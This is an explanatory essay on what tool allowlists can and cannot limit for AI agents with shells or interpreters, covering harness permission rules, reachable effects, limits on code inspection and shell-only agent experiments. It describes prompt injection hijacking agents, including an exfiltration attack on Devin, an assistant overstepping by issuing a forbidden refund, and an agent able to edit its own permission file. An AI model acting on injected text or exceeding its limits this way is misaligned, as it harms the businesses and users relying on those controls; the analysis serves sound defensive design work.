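# What a tool allowlist can limit when an AI model has a shell, a code interpreter or a browser

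## How models use tools and what an allowlist is meant to promise

A tool allowlist sets out what an AI model may do beyond writing text, including the functions it may call, the commands it may run and the internet addresses it may contact. Ordinary software around the model blocks everything else or requires a person's approval first. Developers use allowlists to turn a general-purpose model into a product with a limited job.

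There are many tools an allowlist could include. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software, and a growing share take actions.

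A much smaller example is an online shop that puts a language model on its customer chat and gives it three tools. The first takes an order number and returns the order's items, price and delivery status. The second searches the shop's help pages. The third refunds up to $50 on an order, and a call for a larger amount fails. These are narrow tools, meaning that each takes fixed arguments and has one defined kind of effect. The model has no tool for sending email, changing a delivery address or browsing the customer database.

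### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a customer writes that a $20 mug arrived broken, and gives the order number. The model receives the message along with each tool's name, purpose and arguments, but it doesn't see the tools' code. It then writes a short structured request that names the lookup tool and the order number, instead of answering the customer.

At this point nothing has happened in the shop's systems. Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, *How tool use works*, says the model "never runs anything on its own". The harness, the ordinary software around the model, checks the request against the rules. If the rules permit the call, the harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the conversation. The model then uses the order details to write another request, for a $20 refund. The harness checks that request too and carries it out. The loop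 ends when the model writes an ordinary reply or stops for another reason, such as a length limit.

In Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the developer also returns error messages to the model, as flagged tool results, and the model works the failure into its answer. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a person who rejects an action can type a reason, which the model receives before continuing its work. The refusal blocks one call, but the model can still look for another way to finish the job, although it has few alternatives if it has only three narrow tools.

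The harness checks the model's tool requests against the allowlist. This can work because the requests have to pass through software that somebody else wrote, but that software is not always the developer's own. Anthropic can run web search, page fetching and code execution on its own servers, where a single request may set off several searches or code runs before the developer's application receives anything. In that case, the developer decides in advance whether to switch the tool on, and usually learns about the individual calls afterwards.

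### Allowlists, denylists and approval requests

A denylist is the reverse of an allowlist. It names what the harness refuses and allows everything else. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gives the standard argument for preferring an allowlist. One of its eight design principles for security, credited to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965, is to base access on permission rather than exclusion, because the designers of any large system will overlook something. If the shop forgets to put the help-page search on its allowlist, the assistant starts giving poor answers, somebody complains, and a developer fixes it. If the shop relies on a denylist and forgets to name a tool that changes bank details, everything appears to work, and the mistake may go unnoticed for months.

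Between allowing a tool call and blocking it, the harness can pause and ask a person, or sometimes another model, for approval. OpenAI's programming agent Codex, for example, lets developers send eligible requests to a reviewing agent instead of the user, according to the company's *Agent approvals & security*.

Real harnesses mix all of these, and the order in which they apply the rules matters. Claude Code applies its deny rules first, then its ask rules, then its allow rules, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrow allow rule. Docker's *Permissions* describes a harness that applies allow rules before ask rules. A call that matches both an ask rule and an allow rule therefore prompts the user in Claude Code but runs without a prompt in Docker's harness.

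Calls that match no rule are a bigger problem. Despite its name, the "allowed tools" setting in Anthropic's kit for building agents isn't an allowlist by itself. It approves the listed tools in advance but leaves the others available, and the session's general permission mode determines what happens to them. Anthropic warns that in the mode that skips permission prompts, the model can still run shell commands and edit files even if the list contains only the file-reading tool. To get something close to a real allowlist, the developer has to pair the setting with a different mode, which refuses any call that would otherwise prompt for approval. Even then, calls that never needed approval, such as reading files in the working folder, go through. To remove a built-in tool, the developer has to deny it by name, and the harness then hides it from the model.

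An allowlist can also grow one approval at a time, without anyone designing the whole list. When a user of Claude Code approves a shell command and chooses not to be asked again, the harness saves a rule that can apply to every later session in that code repository.

Developers write lists at three levels: tools, shell commands and network addresses. In a list of tools, each entry names a whole function, as in the shop's list of three. When a tool runs typed shell commands, its name indicates almost nothing about what a given call will do, so the entries describe commands instead. OpenAI lets Codex users allow, forbid or require a prompt for commands according to how they begin. In a list of network addresses, each entry names an internet host. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* offers an empty list to fill in, a preset list of sites from which programmers download software components, or no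 restriction. The developer can also limit traffic to the kinds of request meant for fetching data rather than sending it.

A limit at one level doesn't carry over to another. Anthropic notes that restricting the page-fetching tool to certain sites does not cut off the network if the model also has a shell, because the model can use the shell to reach any address.

### What developers want from the list

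An allowlist is attractive because a developer can find out what the shop's three tools can do by reading three short programs. The shop then doesn't need to know everything the model might try, which nobody could learn by reading a large model.

Developers could instead write "never refund more than $50" into the model's instructions, and many will do that as well. But Anthropic says of Claude Code that instructions shape what the model tries and don't change what the harness allows. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why this difference matters for security. A model's behaviour is probabilistic, and no one can currently prove that a language model will always enforce a policy. If a guard correctly refuses 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the remaining 1%. Code that compares the refund amount with 50 doesn't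 have this gap, provided every refund passes through it.

In 2019, Eric Drexler described a similar arrangement on a much larger scale, in which advanced AI consists of many services, each limited to its own task, rather than a single unrestricted agent. An allowlist is a low-effort attempt at the same result. The developer restricts the model's connections to the world without making the model itself less general.

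Surapani and colleagues describe the aim in terms of human authority, meaning that a person should be able to delegate a bounded task, see what the agent did with that authority, intervene while it runs, and contest the outcome. An allowlist mostly helps to bound the task. It doesn't record why the assistant refunded the mug or give the shop a way to get the money back.

### Mistakes, hijacking and overreach

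The list should hold in three situations, which have quite different causes.

The plainest is a mistake. A customer mentions two orders in one message, and the assistant refunds the wrong one.

Hijacking means that an outsider takes over the model by prompt injection, which is text in a web page, file or message that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. This is possible because the tool-call cycle puts tool results into the same conversation as the shop's instructions and the customer's questions, all of it as text. Suppose the lookup tool returns the gift note that a buyer typed at checkout, and the note contains instructions addressed to the assistant. The model may follow them, even though the shop meant the note only as data.

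Developers can't simply train this tendency away, because it is also useful. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent asked to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent opens the page, finds that the issue depends on another one, and summarises both. It has changed its task because of something it read, and the user is glad it did. An attack differs from this in where the text came from and how far it moves the task, and current agents have poor information about the text's source.

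A model can overreach without an attacker or an accidental error. For example, a customer asks a shop's assistant about a late parcel. The shop's instructions allow only an apology, but the assistant issues a $50 refund because that would satisfy the customer. The refund serves the goal the shop gave the assistant, but the shop had prohibited it only in the instructions and had not blocked it.

The harness can't reliably tell whether a call comes from a confused model, a hijacked one or an overeager one, because it receives the tool's name and arguments but no reliable account of the reason for the call. The greatest strength of an allowlist is that it doesn't need to know the reason. It makes an unlisted tool unavailable in all three cases, so the developer doesn't have to predict which will occur. For the same reason, it offers no protection in any of these cases when the list permits the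 call.

Hijacking is a harsher test of an allowlist than the model's own mistakes. A dangerous tool that the model rarely uses will rarely cause an accident, but an attacker will go straight for the worst thing the list permits. Assessing the risk of hijacking therefore means examining the list's reachable effects, which are all the changes and disclosures that some permitted sequence of calls could cause. A developer who has watched the assistant behave well for a month has learned something about the risk of mistakes but very little about the risk of hijacking.

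### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

Security engineers worked on these problems long before language models, and three of their ideas carry over almost unchanged.

Least privilege means giving a component only the authority its task needs. Authority is what a running process may read, change or contact, including through the keys it holds. Saltzer and Schroeder use an airline to show how authority can differ. A reservation agent can make bookings and cancel them for passengers the agent can name. A boarding agent can also print the passenger list for a flight. The airline may withhold that list from reservation agents so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management.

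Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, describe an AI assistant asked to summarise one email. The assistant does not need tools that send, forward or delete mail. If it has them anyway and reads a message written by an attacker, the defence depends entirely on the model refusing the attacker's instructions.

"What the task needs" changes with each request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to post a comment on a particular GitLab issue. The agent should be able only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write. A fixed list has to cover every task the agent might receive, so it will permit too much for nearly all of them.

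Iyer and Babu propose an allowlist that changes as the work proceeds. A risky tool appears only when the next step requires it and a trusted source has confirmed the authorisation. On their own benchmark, with the harness enforcing the list, this eliminated the high-risk calls that the injected text was meant to induce, and tests with seven hosted models showed the same pattern. The protection collapsed when injected text could forge the authorisation. I think this is good evidence that the mechanism works when its assumptions hold, but weak evidence about ordinary deployments, where somebody has to label every tool's risk correctly. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that the list also doesn't stop a model from calling a permitted tool with the wrong arguments.

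Complete mediation is the principle that every access must be checked. In an example from the University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code, the agent can reach a file, including one that contains secrets, through its built-in file tools or through the shell and any program the shell starts. A control on one path does not automatically cover the other. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted designers to be sceptical of any system that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. The option not to be asked again fits that description.

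The term "confused deputy" comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a nearly true story from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics, so the company gave it permission to write files in its own directory, which also held the billing records. When a customer named the billing file as the place for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler having authority from both the customer and the company, with no way to keep the two apart.

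The support assistant is in the same position. It reads orders with the shop's authority, but the customer chooses the order number. If someone types in another customer's number, the allowlist permits the lookup because the assistant may call that tool, and nothing checks whether that person may see the order. Hardy's remedy was to make a program use a specific permission for each file. The equivalent here is a lookup tool that can reach only the logged-in customer's orders.

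Hardy also points out that the compiler's code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when the company later gave the compiler permission to write in that directory. Finding the problem in advance would have meant examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. A developer who adds a fourth tool to the shop's three has to do the same kind of check.

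## What makes a tool general

Suppose the shop's fourth tool is a Python code interpreter. The shop reasonably adds it because language models sometimes make arithmetic mistakes, and a customer who bought six items with two discount codes wants the right total. The interpreter takes up one line on the allowlist, just like the order lookup, which accepts only an order number, but it runs any program the model sends it.

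An interpreter is a general tool, meaning that it takes programs or open-ended instructions as arguments and can do nearly anything its environment permits. How much this generality matters depends on the environment. People often overlook this because they assume that a tool able to compute anything is also permitted to affect anything.

### Computation and authority

A programming language is Turing-complete if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any calculation that any computer can. Python is Turing-complete, but that is mostly not why it poses a risk. In *Intent-Driven Computing*, McCann (2026) points out that Turing completeness concerns the functions a language can compute and has nothing to do with the effects it can cause. McCann describes a language with a layer that can perform any computation but has no instruction for reading a file or contacting a server. A program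 in that layer could work out the shop's ideal refund policy but could not issue a refund.

A tool's authority is separate from its generality, and the two can differ widely. A calculator, which takes a sum and returns a number, has hardly any of either.

A database query language may not be much better than the calculator at general computation. Basic queries in SQL, the most common such language, always finish, and only newer features such as recursion make it Turing-complete. But one short SQL statement can delete every order if the shop connects the model to its database through an administrator's account, whereas SQL can do no damage through an account that can only read the help pages.

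A Python interpreter on an empty machine with no network connection can compute anything, but it can affect the outside world only through the text it returns to the model. That text can influence what the model or a person does next. The same interpreter, installed on a developer's laptop and run under her account, can read her email, delete her files and use her saved passwords to change her company's software.

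Computing power matters once a program has some authority to use, because it lets the program combine permitted operations in any order and react to what it finds. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) mention a standard text-processing utility, present on every Unix-like computer, whose small built-in language is Turing-complete. They consider it more important that the utility can also start a shell, which lets it do anything the user's account can do.

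### Reachable effects

To state precisely how much a tool can do, it helps to consider only what its calls change, however they are written. Chen and Lin do this for shell commands in their study of denylists, where they define an operation as a function from an old state of the system to a new one. Two commands with different names and inner workings perform the same operation if they change the state in the same way. A rule on a list, however, matches the text of a command, and the command's effect is determined only when it runs.

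The same idea, adapted here only for explanation, gives a definition of reachable effects. Chen and Lin apply their definition to seven kinds of file operation and don't use it to describe authority.

Let *s* be the current state of everything the shop cares about, including its files, its account balances and the information that outsiders hold. Including outsiders' information means that sending the customer list to a stranger counts as a change. Each call to a tool *t* turns the current state into a new one. Let R(*t*, *s*) be the set of states that some finite sequence of permitted calls to *t* could produce from *s*. The tool's reachable effects are the differences between *s* and the states in that set.

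The definition covers sequences of calls because a limit on each call may not limit the total. The shop's refund tool has a $50 limit, but this is the most the shop can lose on one order only if the tool keeps a record of earlier refunds. If it only compares each amount with $50, ten calls can refund $500 on the same order.

Authority can be defined in the same way, as the set A(*s*) of all states that a process could produce from *s* by any sequence of the operations open to it, including operations that become possible along the way. If the process can read a file that contains a password, A(*s*) includes every state it could produce by using that password, even before it reads the file.

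A tool that acts only through a process can't exceed that process's authority, so R(*t*, *s*) always lies within A(*s*). For a narrow tool it is usually a tiny part of A(*s*). For a general tool the two sets are the same, or close to it, because for any sequence of permitted operations there is a program that performs it. Suppose the developer now adds another tool, *u*, under the same authority. Whatever *t* and *u* do together still lies within A(*s*), and *t* could already reach all of A(*s*) alone:

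R({*t*, *u*}, *s*) = A(*s*) = R(*t*, *s*)

So adding or removing *u* doesn't change what can happen. A shop that takes the refund tool off the list because it worries about refunds is no safer if the interpreter can issue them. The tool may still be worth having, since a dedicated refund tool is easier for a model to use correctly than a program written from scratch, and easier for the shop to log.

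### The refund key

Whether the interpreter can issue refunds depends on where the shop keeps its key, a secret string of characters. The refund tool sends this key to the shop's payment company to prove that a request comes from the shop. Suppose the payment company accepts any refund up to the price of the order. The shop's $50 cap exists only in the refund tool's code.

In the simplest design, the refund tool and the interpreter run on the same machine under the same account, and the key sits in a settings file. The refund tool reads the file, checks the amount against the $50 cap and contacts the payment company. The interpreter can read the same file and contact the same company, so a program run there can refund a $900 order in full. The refund tool's code hasn't changed and its check still works, but the cap no longer limits refunds because they don't have to go through the tool. Hardy's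 compiler at Tymshare went wrong in much the same way, through a change in the permissions around correct code.

The shop could instead move the key to a separate service on another machine. The service accepts an order number and an amount, adds up earlier refunds on that order, and refuses anything that would bring the total above $50. It uses the key only for refunds that pass this check. The interpreter can send requests to the service but can't read its files or memory. No code the model writes can get around the cap on each order, but a program could still refund $50 on every order it can name. Across thousands of orders that is a lot of money, so the shop may also want a daily limit.

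This works only if the interpreter can't tamper with anything the service relies on. If the service checks earlier refunds in a database that the interpreter can edit, a program can erase the record and request more refunds. The allowlist can have the same weakness. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a programming agent that could change its own settings file, including the list of commands it could run without approval.

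They also describe an attack on Devin, another programming agent, in which injected text led the agent to use its ordinary tools to send secrets from its working environment to an outside server. Developers can't always prevent this by withholding every key, because a programming agent may need one to upload finished software. Access control can only determine whether the agent gets the key, but the developer wants the agent to use it only for that upload. Security engineers enforce this kind of restriction by labeling sensitive data and tracking the labels through a program. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that with a language model, one currently has to assume that everything the model writes carries every label from its input, so the labels soon stop distinguishing sensitive data from other data. A separate service that holds the key avoids part of this problem because the model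 can use the key without reading it.

### The argument and its premises

The general argument about allowlists goes as follows:

1. A list limits what a model can bring about only if each tool on the list has limited effects.
2. The only limit on a general tool's effects is the authority of its process.
3. The model can find the program it needs.
4. So once the list contains a general tool, the rest of the list is idle within that authority.

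An allowlist needs limited tools, which seems almost self-evident because the list can't be more restrictive than its least restricted tool. Limited tools aren't enough, though, because they can also add up to broad power. The better objection to this requirement is that it ignores which tools the model is likely to use. A model with both a refund tool and an interpreter will probably use the refund tool for refunds, so the list does affect ordinary use. This is a fair point about mistakes, but an attacker would choose the less usual route through the interpreter.

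The premise about authority is false for some tools that run programs. McCann's layer, for example, has no file or network instructions, and code in that layer can't get around their absence. In practice, the bigger problem is that developers misjudge a tool's authority. The shop may think of the interpreter as a better calculator and forget that its process can read the settings file. An analyst can study an ordinary phone app's code to see which permissions it needs. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that this doesn't work for agents, because there is no fixed program to study. The model can act as any possible program, so someone has to set its privileges from outside.

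Experiments that replace many tools with one give the most direct evidence of whether a model can find the program it needs. A hijacked model may need less skill than the models in those experiments, because the attacker can put the program in the injected text.

The premise also repairs a flaw in the formal definition. Under that definition, an interpreter with a network connection can reach the shop's money even when a separate service holds the key, because one of the programs it could run contains the right key by chance. The effects that matter are those of programs that someone could find with a realistic amount of effort. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, discuss a measure along these lines. It rates an agent by how hard it is to construct an input that leads to a dangerous request, counting both the length of the shortest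 recipe for that input and the time the recipe takes to run. Each additional point on the scale corresponds to one more symbol in the recipe or a doubling of its running time. They concede that the measure isn't practical, since the number of inputs to check grows exponentially.

With these qualifications, the conclusion holds, but only for actions the general tool has permission to take. If the interpreter has no equivalent access, a refund service on another machine still adds a capability, and so does a web search that runs on someone else's servers.

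Franco and Gershenson prove a more abstract version. Their agent may use only approved tools, including an interpreter and a program that may or may not finish. The agent runs that program and, if it finishes, passes a dangerous program to the interpreter as data. They describe this as moving the danger from the "program channel" to the "data channel". Every request names an approved tool, so a check against the list finds nothing wrong on any input. But no algorithm can determine for every input whether the first program will finish, and therefore whether the dangerous one will run.

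### Inspecting the code before it runs

The most serious objection to the argument is that the harness receives each program before the interpreter does, so it could check programs and block the harmful ones. If this check worked perfectly, the interpreter would have a limit besides its authority, and the allowlist would be useful again.

A theorem that H. G. Rice published in 1953 rules out perfect inspection. It applies to any property of a program's behavior, rather than its text, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly determine, for every program in a Turing-complete language, whether it has the property. McCann lists "stays within its refund limit" as an example of such a property.

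Suppose the shop had an inspector that could always tell whether a program would break the refund limit. For any program, we could write a new one that first runs the original and then refunds $500. The new program breaks the limit exactly when the original finishes, so the inspector could determine, for every program, whether it finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that.

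*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸, but the conjecture is unproven, so nobody knows whether the program is safe. Pérez-Acle ran it for up to a million steps without a violation. A similar program, which tested the false claim that every square is below one million, broke the rule at step 1,001. Running a program can reveal a violation, but a clean run so far doesn't rule out a later one.

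Real computers have finite memory and developers impose time limits, so these theorems don't strictly apply to them, but checking an agent can still take a lot of computation. Franco and Gershenson show that when everything is bounded, an algorithm can always decide whether an agent is safe, but a checker that only observes the agent's responses may have to try every situation the agent could be in. For an agent that remembers ten digits at a time, their formula gives a little over ten billion situations. Even a checker that can read the agent's full description faces a problem that, in the worst case, has no known efficient solution.

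Pérez-Acle obtains a similar result for programs with a time limit, using a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker concluded. Any checker that finishes early is wrong about that program. In a simulation, eight checkers each faced a program written against them, and only the checker that ran the program for the whole time limit was always right. In the worst case, therefore, an inspection that never makes a mistake can't be much faster than running the program in a sandbox, which limits what the program can touch.

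This shouldn't worry the shop much where ordinary mistakes are concerned. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, a test that ran for only eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, but a test of 128 steps missed none at any program length. Random programs aren't a good sample of what a model writes, but the result fits Pérez-Acle's conclusion that the obstacle lies in adversarial cases rather than typical ones. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, likewise stress that their impossibility results set no minimum error rate in everyday use.

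Hijacking is different, because an attacker writes the program with the inspector in mind. This doesn't require number theory, because a program can fetch further instructions while it runs, and its effects then depend on text the inspector has never read. The theorems assume an inspector with the complete code and unlimited time, which is more than a real harness has.

### Refusing whatever lacks a proof

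Despite Rice's theorem, an inspector can block every unsafe program by refusing any program it can't prove safe. This is an allowlist for programs, and it follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to base access on permission rather than exclusion.

Linux has one such inspector, the eBPF verifier, which checks small programs that extend the operating system's core. It admits those it can prove safe and rejects the rest. Under another scheme, proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof that it is safe. The machine only has to check the proof, which is much easier than finding one.

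A strict inspector also refuses safe programs. Amer and colleagues show that when no algorithm can always decide whether an output follows a rule, an inspector that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones, as long as the model could in principle write any text. Better engineering can make these mistaken refusals less common but can't eliminate them.

The shop can learn little about its own programs from "infinitely many", and Pérez-Acle's measurements suggest that the loss varies a great deal. Pérez-Acle tested strict methods on all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language. For 98.2% of them, the methods could certify without error whether the program obeyed a ban on one action. For the rule that a program's published output must not depend on a secret, the figure was 42.6% of the programs whose status Pérez-Acle could establish.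 Cruder checks lose more. In a separate test on tiny machines, Pérez-Acle admitted only those that contained no forbidden action, even an unused one. This let through 71.9% of the safe machines with three internal states, but only 47.3% of those with five. Pérez-Acle attributes these losses to the crude check, since exact answers are possible for machines this small.

Strict inspection could work fairly well for the shop, which wanted help with arithmetic. The harness could accept only programs that use numbers, a few operations and loops of fixed length, and refuse any that could open a file or a network connection. The discount calculation would pass, but the interpreter would then be a powerful calculator, with effects narrow enough for a developer to describe in a sentence. Inspection makes the allowlist effective by making the tool less general. An agent that has to install software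 and fix whatever breaks can't give up that generality, because its job requires the operations a strict inspector would refuse.

Amer and colleagues suggest using a monitor instead of a guard. A guard checks a program before it runs, whereas a monitor checks each action as the program attempts it and can stop the program before the action takes effect. They prove that a perfect monitor exists exactly when an algorithm can decide which sequences of actions the rule forbids. This condition is far easier to meet. No guard can determine for every program whether it will ever exceed the refund limit, but the service that holds the refund key only has to add up the refunds and compare the total with 50.

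McCann builds the whole language on this principle. Programs can only produce requests, which are finite pieces of data, and a separate mediator decides on each request before anything happens. Machine-checked proofs support the central claims, but they depend on programs having no other route to the outside world, and McCann acknowledges that most existing languages don't meet that condition. Python on the shop's machine doesn't meet it, so the operating system and the placement of the keys have to close the other routes. A monitor also enforces only the rule it has. A $49 refund to the wrong customer is within the limit, and the refund service will pay it unless the shop has also written a rule about who may receive the money.

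## Experiments that replace many tools with one

The argument about general tools depends on a model being able to find the program it needs. Researchers and companies have produced a good deal of evidence on this, mostly while looking for cheaper or more accurate agents. They take away an agent's specialised tools, leave it a shell or a code interpreter, and measure how much of its work it can still do.

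### Editing without an editing tool

*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) reports the most careful of these comparisons. It tested two programming agents with three sets of tools. The default set has tools for reading, searching, editing and writing files, plus a shell. The shell set keeps the shell and the tools for reading and searching, but not the ones for editing. The last set has only execute_code, which runs Python programs and shell commands and keeps its state between calls.

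The agents were Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each attempted 93 computation tasks, such as processing a dataset, in which a hidden program grades the file the agent produces. Each also attempted 100 repair tasks from SWE-bench, a widely used collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. In a repair task, the agent changes the project's code, and hidden tests then check whether the bug is gone. Each agent tried each task three times with each tool set, for almost 3,500 runs in total. The harness deleted the project's history, which contains the human programmer's fix, and added the grading tests only after the agent had finished, so that the agents couldn't copy the answer.

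The table compares execute_code alone with the cheaper of the other two sets, which was the shell set for computation and the default set for repairs.

| Tasks | Agent | Difference in pass rate | Difference in cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computation | Claude Code | 0.0 points | 24.6% lower |
| Computation | Codex | 2.5 points higher | 6.7% lower (not significant) |
| Repair | Claude Code | 1.7 points lower | 14.4% higher (not significant) |
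| Repair | Codex | 0.3 points higher | 19.9% lower |

The pass rates for the three tool sets were within three percentage points of each other, and none of the differences is statistically significant.

So the agents could still edit files without the editing tool. An agent can't pass a repair task without changing a file, and on 49 of the 100 repair tasks, Claude Code passed at least two of its three attempts with every tool set. Codex did so on 42. If a developer removes the editing tools from the allowlist to make an assistant read-only but leaves the shell, the assistant can still rewrite the whole project.

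The reason is that the tools overlap. Yang and colleagues point out that ordinary shell utilities can do everything that Claude Code's tools for reading, searching and writing files do. The editing tool is a partial exception, because it replaces an exact piece of text in one step, which is awkward to do from a shell.

The awkwardness affected the cost but not the result. With only execute_code, Claude Code had to write a small program for every change, so it produced 39.9% more text on the repair tasks, and the extra text grew with the size of the edits. Much of the extra cost came from tasks where the agent struggled. On the 49 tasks that it passed with every tool set, the cost gap shrank from 14.4% to 4.1%. Codex saved money on repairs because it combined several lookups in one program, which reduced tool calls from 23 to about 17 per run, and because it kept the longest results short.

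A study of 100 repair tasks could easily miss a loss of a few points. A loss that small might matter to somebody choosing an agent, but it matters little to somebody who removes a tool to prevent editing. That safeguard would have to make editing fail nearly every time, and here editing succeeded about as often as before.

The Codex results have a further weakness, because Codex has no setting that switches off its built-in patching tool. In the restricted runs, the researchers instead told the model not to use it, so only the Claude Code runs test what happens when the harness removes a tool. The model mostly followed the instruction. In the repair runs the researchers audited, it used the patching tool 7 times with the shell set and 4 times with execute_code, compared with 344 times with the default set.

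The audit also shows that monitoring an agent by tool name can miss much of what it does. Codex changed files throughout the restricted runs because the tasks required it, but someone who watched the log only for the patching tool would have concluded that it made almost no edits.

### From SWE-agent to a plain shell

Two years earlier, specialised tools made a much bigger difference. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, argued that language models are a new kind of computer user and need software designed for them, much as programmers benefit from a good code editor. Models of the time struggled with a plain Linux shell, which has no simple command for changing a few lines in the middle of a file and gives no warning when an edit breaks the code. SWE-agent added commands for searching a project, viewing up to 100 lines at a time, and replacing a range of lines. It also automatically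 rejected edits with obvious errors.

With GPT-4 Turbo on 300 SWE-bench tasks, SWE-agent solved 18.0% and an agent with only a shell solved 11.0% when both had seen a worked example. Without the example, they solved 16.3% and 7.3%. These gaps of 7 and 9 percentage points are large given how few tasks either agent solved. The widely cited gap of 10.7 points exaggerates the effect of the tools because it compares SWE-agent with the example to the shell agent without it.

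The researchers also removed the editing command alone, and the success rate fell from 18.0% to 10.3%. This is the closest 2024 counterpart to the later experiment with Claude Code, where the loss was 1.7 points and may have been chance. The agent still fixed bugs without the command, because SWE-agent runs on top of a shell and the model could edit files through that. The command made the model better at editing files, which it already had permission to do.

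Models then improved enough that many developers dropped the special commands. The SWE-agent project released mini-SWE-agent, a program of about 100 lines whose only tool is a shell. SWE-bench uses it to compare models on equal terms and describes the setup on its website as "No tools, no special scaffold structure", although a shell is about as general as a tool can be.

By 1 September 2026, shell-only agents held the top three places in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a public table of results on 500 SWE-bench tasks that human experts had reviewed. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2%, all running in mini-SWE-agent.

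The table also includes models that Vals AI tested both with a bare shell and in a commercial programming agent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% with the shell and 85.8% in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% with the shell and 76.4% in Codex. The shell-only runs cost two to three times as much per task and took about four times as long, so the models may have scored higher because they did more work, rather than because the commercial agents made them worse.

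### Leaked answers and faulty tests

A score of 97% on this benchmark is hard to trust. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because an earlier OpenAI model had not solved them consistently. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In one task, the tests require a new function with a specific name that isn't in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

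OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. The tasks come from public code, so the models had evidently seen some of the answers in training. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, although it had earlier estimated an error rate of only 5–10%. Vals AI has archived its table, citing saturation.

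The two problems together make the highest scores look suspicious. OpenAI found about 82 faulty tasks in its audit and considers them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. A model that failed all of them could score at most about 84%. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so if Vals AI used the same tests, it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. The reviewers may have been too pessimistic about some of these tasks, but a model could also pass them by remembering the original fix, which would give it details that the bug report leaves out.

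This undermines the scores as a measure of programming ability much more than it undermines the point about tools. A model that remembers a fix still has to put it in the right file, and a model with only a shell has to use the shell to do that. Leaked answers could still hide some of the value of specialised tools, because a model that already knows where the bug is has less use for a good search tool. The execute_code study has the same weakness in its repair tasks, but not in its computation tasks, which were new. Pass rates on the computation tasks also barely differed between tool sets, but this is less surprising because all three sets could run code.

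### Code as the format for actions

Developers have another reason to prefer a general tool. In the ordinary tool-call cycle, each request names a single tool. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced CodeAct, in which the model writes a short Python program instead. The program can call several tools, store their results and repeat a step for every item on a list. The shop's assistant could check forty orders with one program rather than forty separate requests.

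Wang and colleagues tested 17 models on 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, comparing code with two fixed formats for tool requests. Code had the highest success rate, or tied for it, with 12 of the models. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code and 53.7% with the next best format, and using code took about two fewer rounds of interaction. The benefit depended heavily on the model. One of Anthropic's smaller models solved 31.7% of the tasks with a fixed format but 20.7% with code, and several open models solved almost none in any format. Code had less of an advantage when each request involved only one tool, because there was nothing to combine or repeat.

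Companies have since adopted the idea to save money. In the execute_code study, Yang and colleagues cite articles by Anthropic and the internet company Cloudflare that report using about 98–99% fewer tokens, the units of text developers pay for. In these systems, the model writes code that calls outside services such as Google Drive or Salesforce. None of the articles includes results on a programming benchmark. Yang and colleagues found far smaller savings for a coding agent's own tools, and possibly a loss in one case.

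The change of format matters for an allowlist even if the savings turn out to be modest. The harness used to receive forty requests, each naming a tool and an order, and could check them one by one. Now it receives one request to run a program. It can still check the calls if each function inside the program passes its request back to the harness. But in Wang and colleagues' approach, the model can also use existing Python packages, which they count as an advantage because developers don't have to build a tool for each job. Those packages add capabilities that nobody listed individually.

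### Two tests on company data

The evidence outside programming is more limited. *We removed 80% of our agent's tools*, published by the cloud company Vercel in December 2025, describes an internal agent that answers employees' questions about business data by writing database queries in SQL. It lists 17 tools in the original version, including ones for searching the data catalogue, planning a query and checking its syntax. Vercel replaced them with one tool that runs shell commands in a sandbox containing the data's documentation and another that runs SQL.

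The old agent answered four of five test questions and the new one answered all five. The new agent was also 3.5 times faster and used about 37% fewer tokens. Five questions are too few to establish a difference in accuracy, since the improvement comes from a single question. The gain in speed is a little more convincing, but the old agent spent more than half of its total time, 724 seconds, on the question it failed. Vercel warns that the change worked only because its documentation was already clear and consistent.

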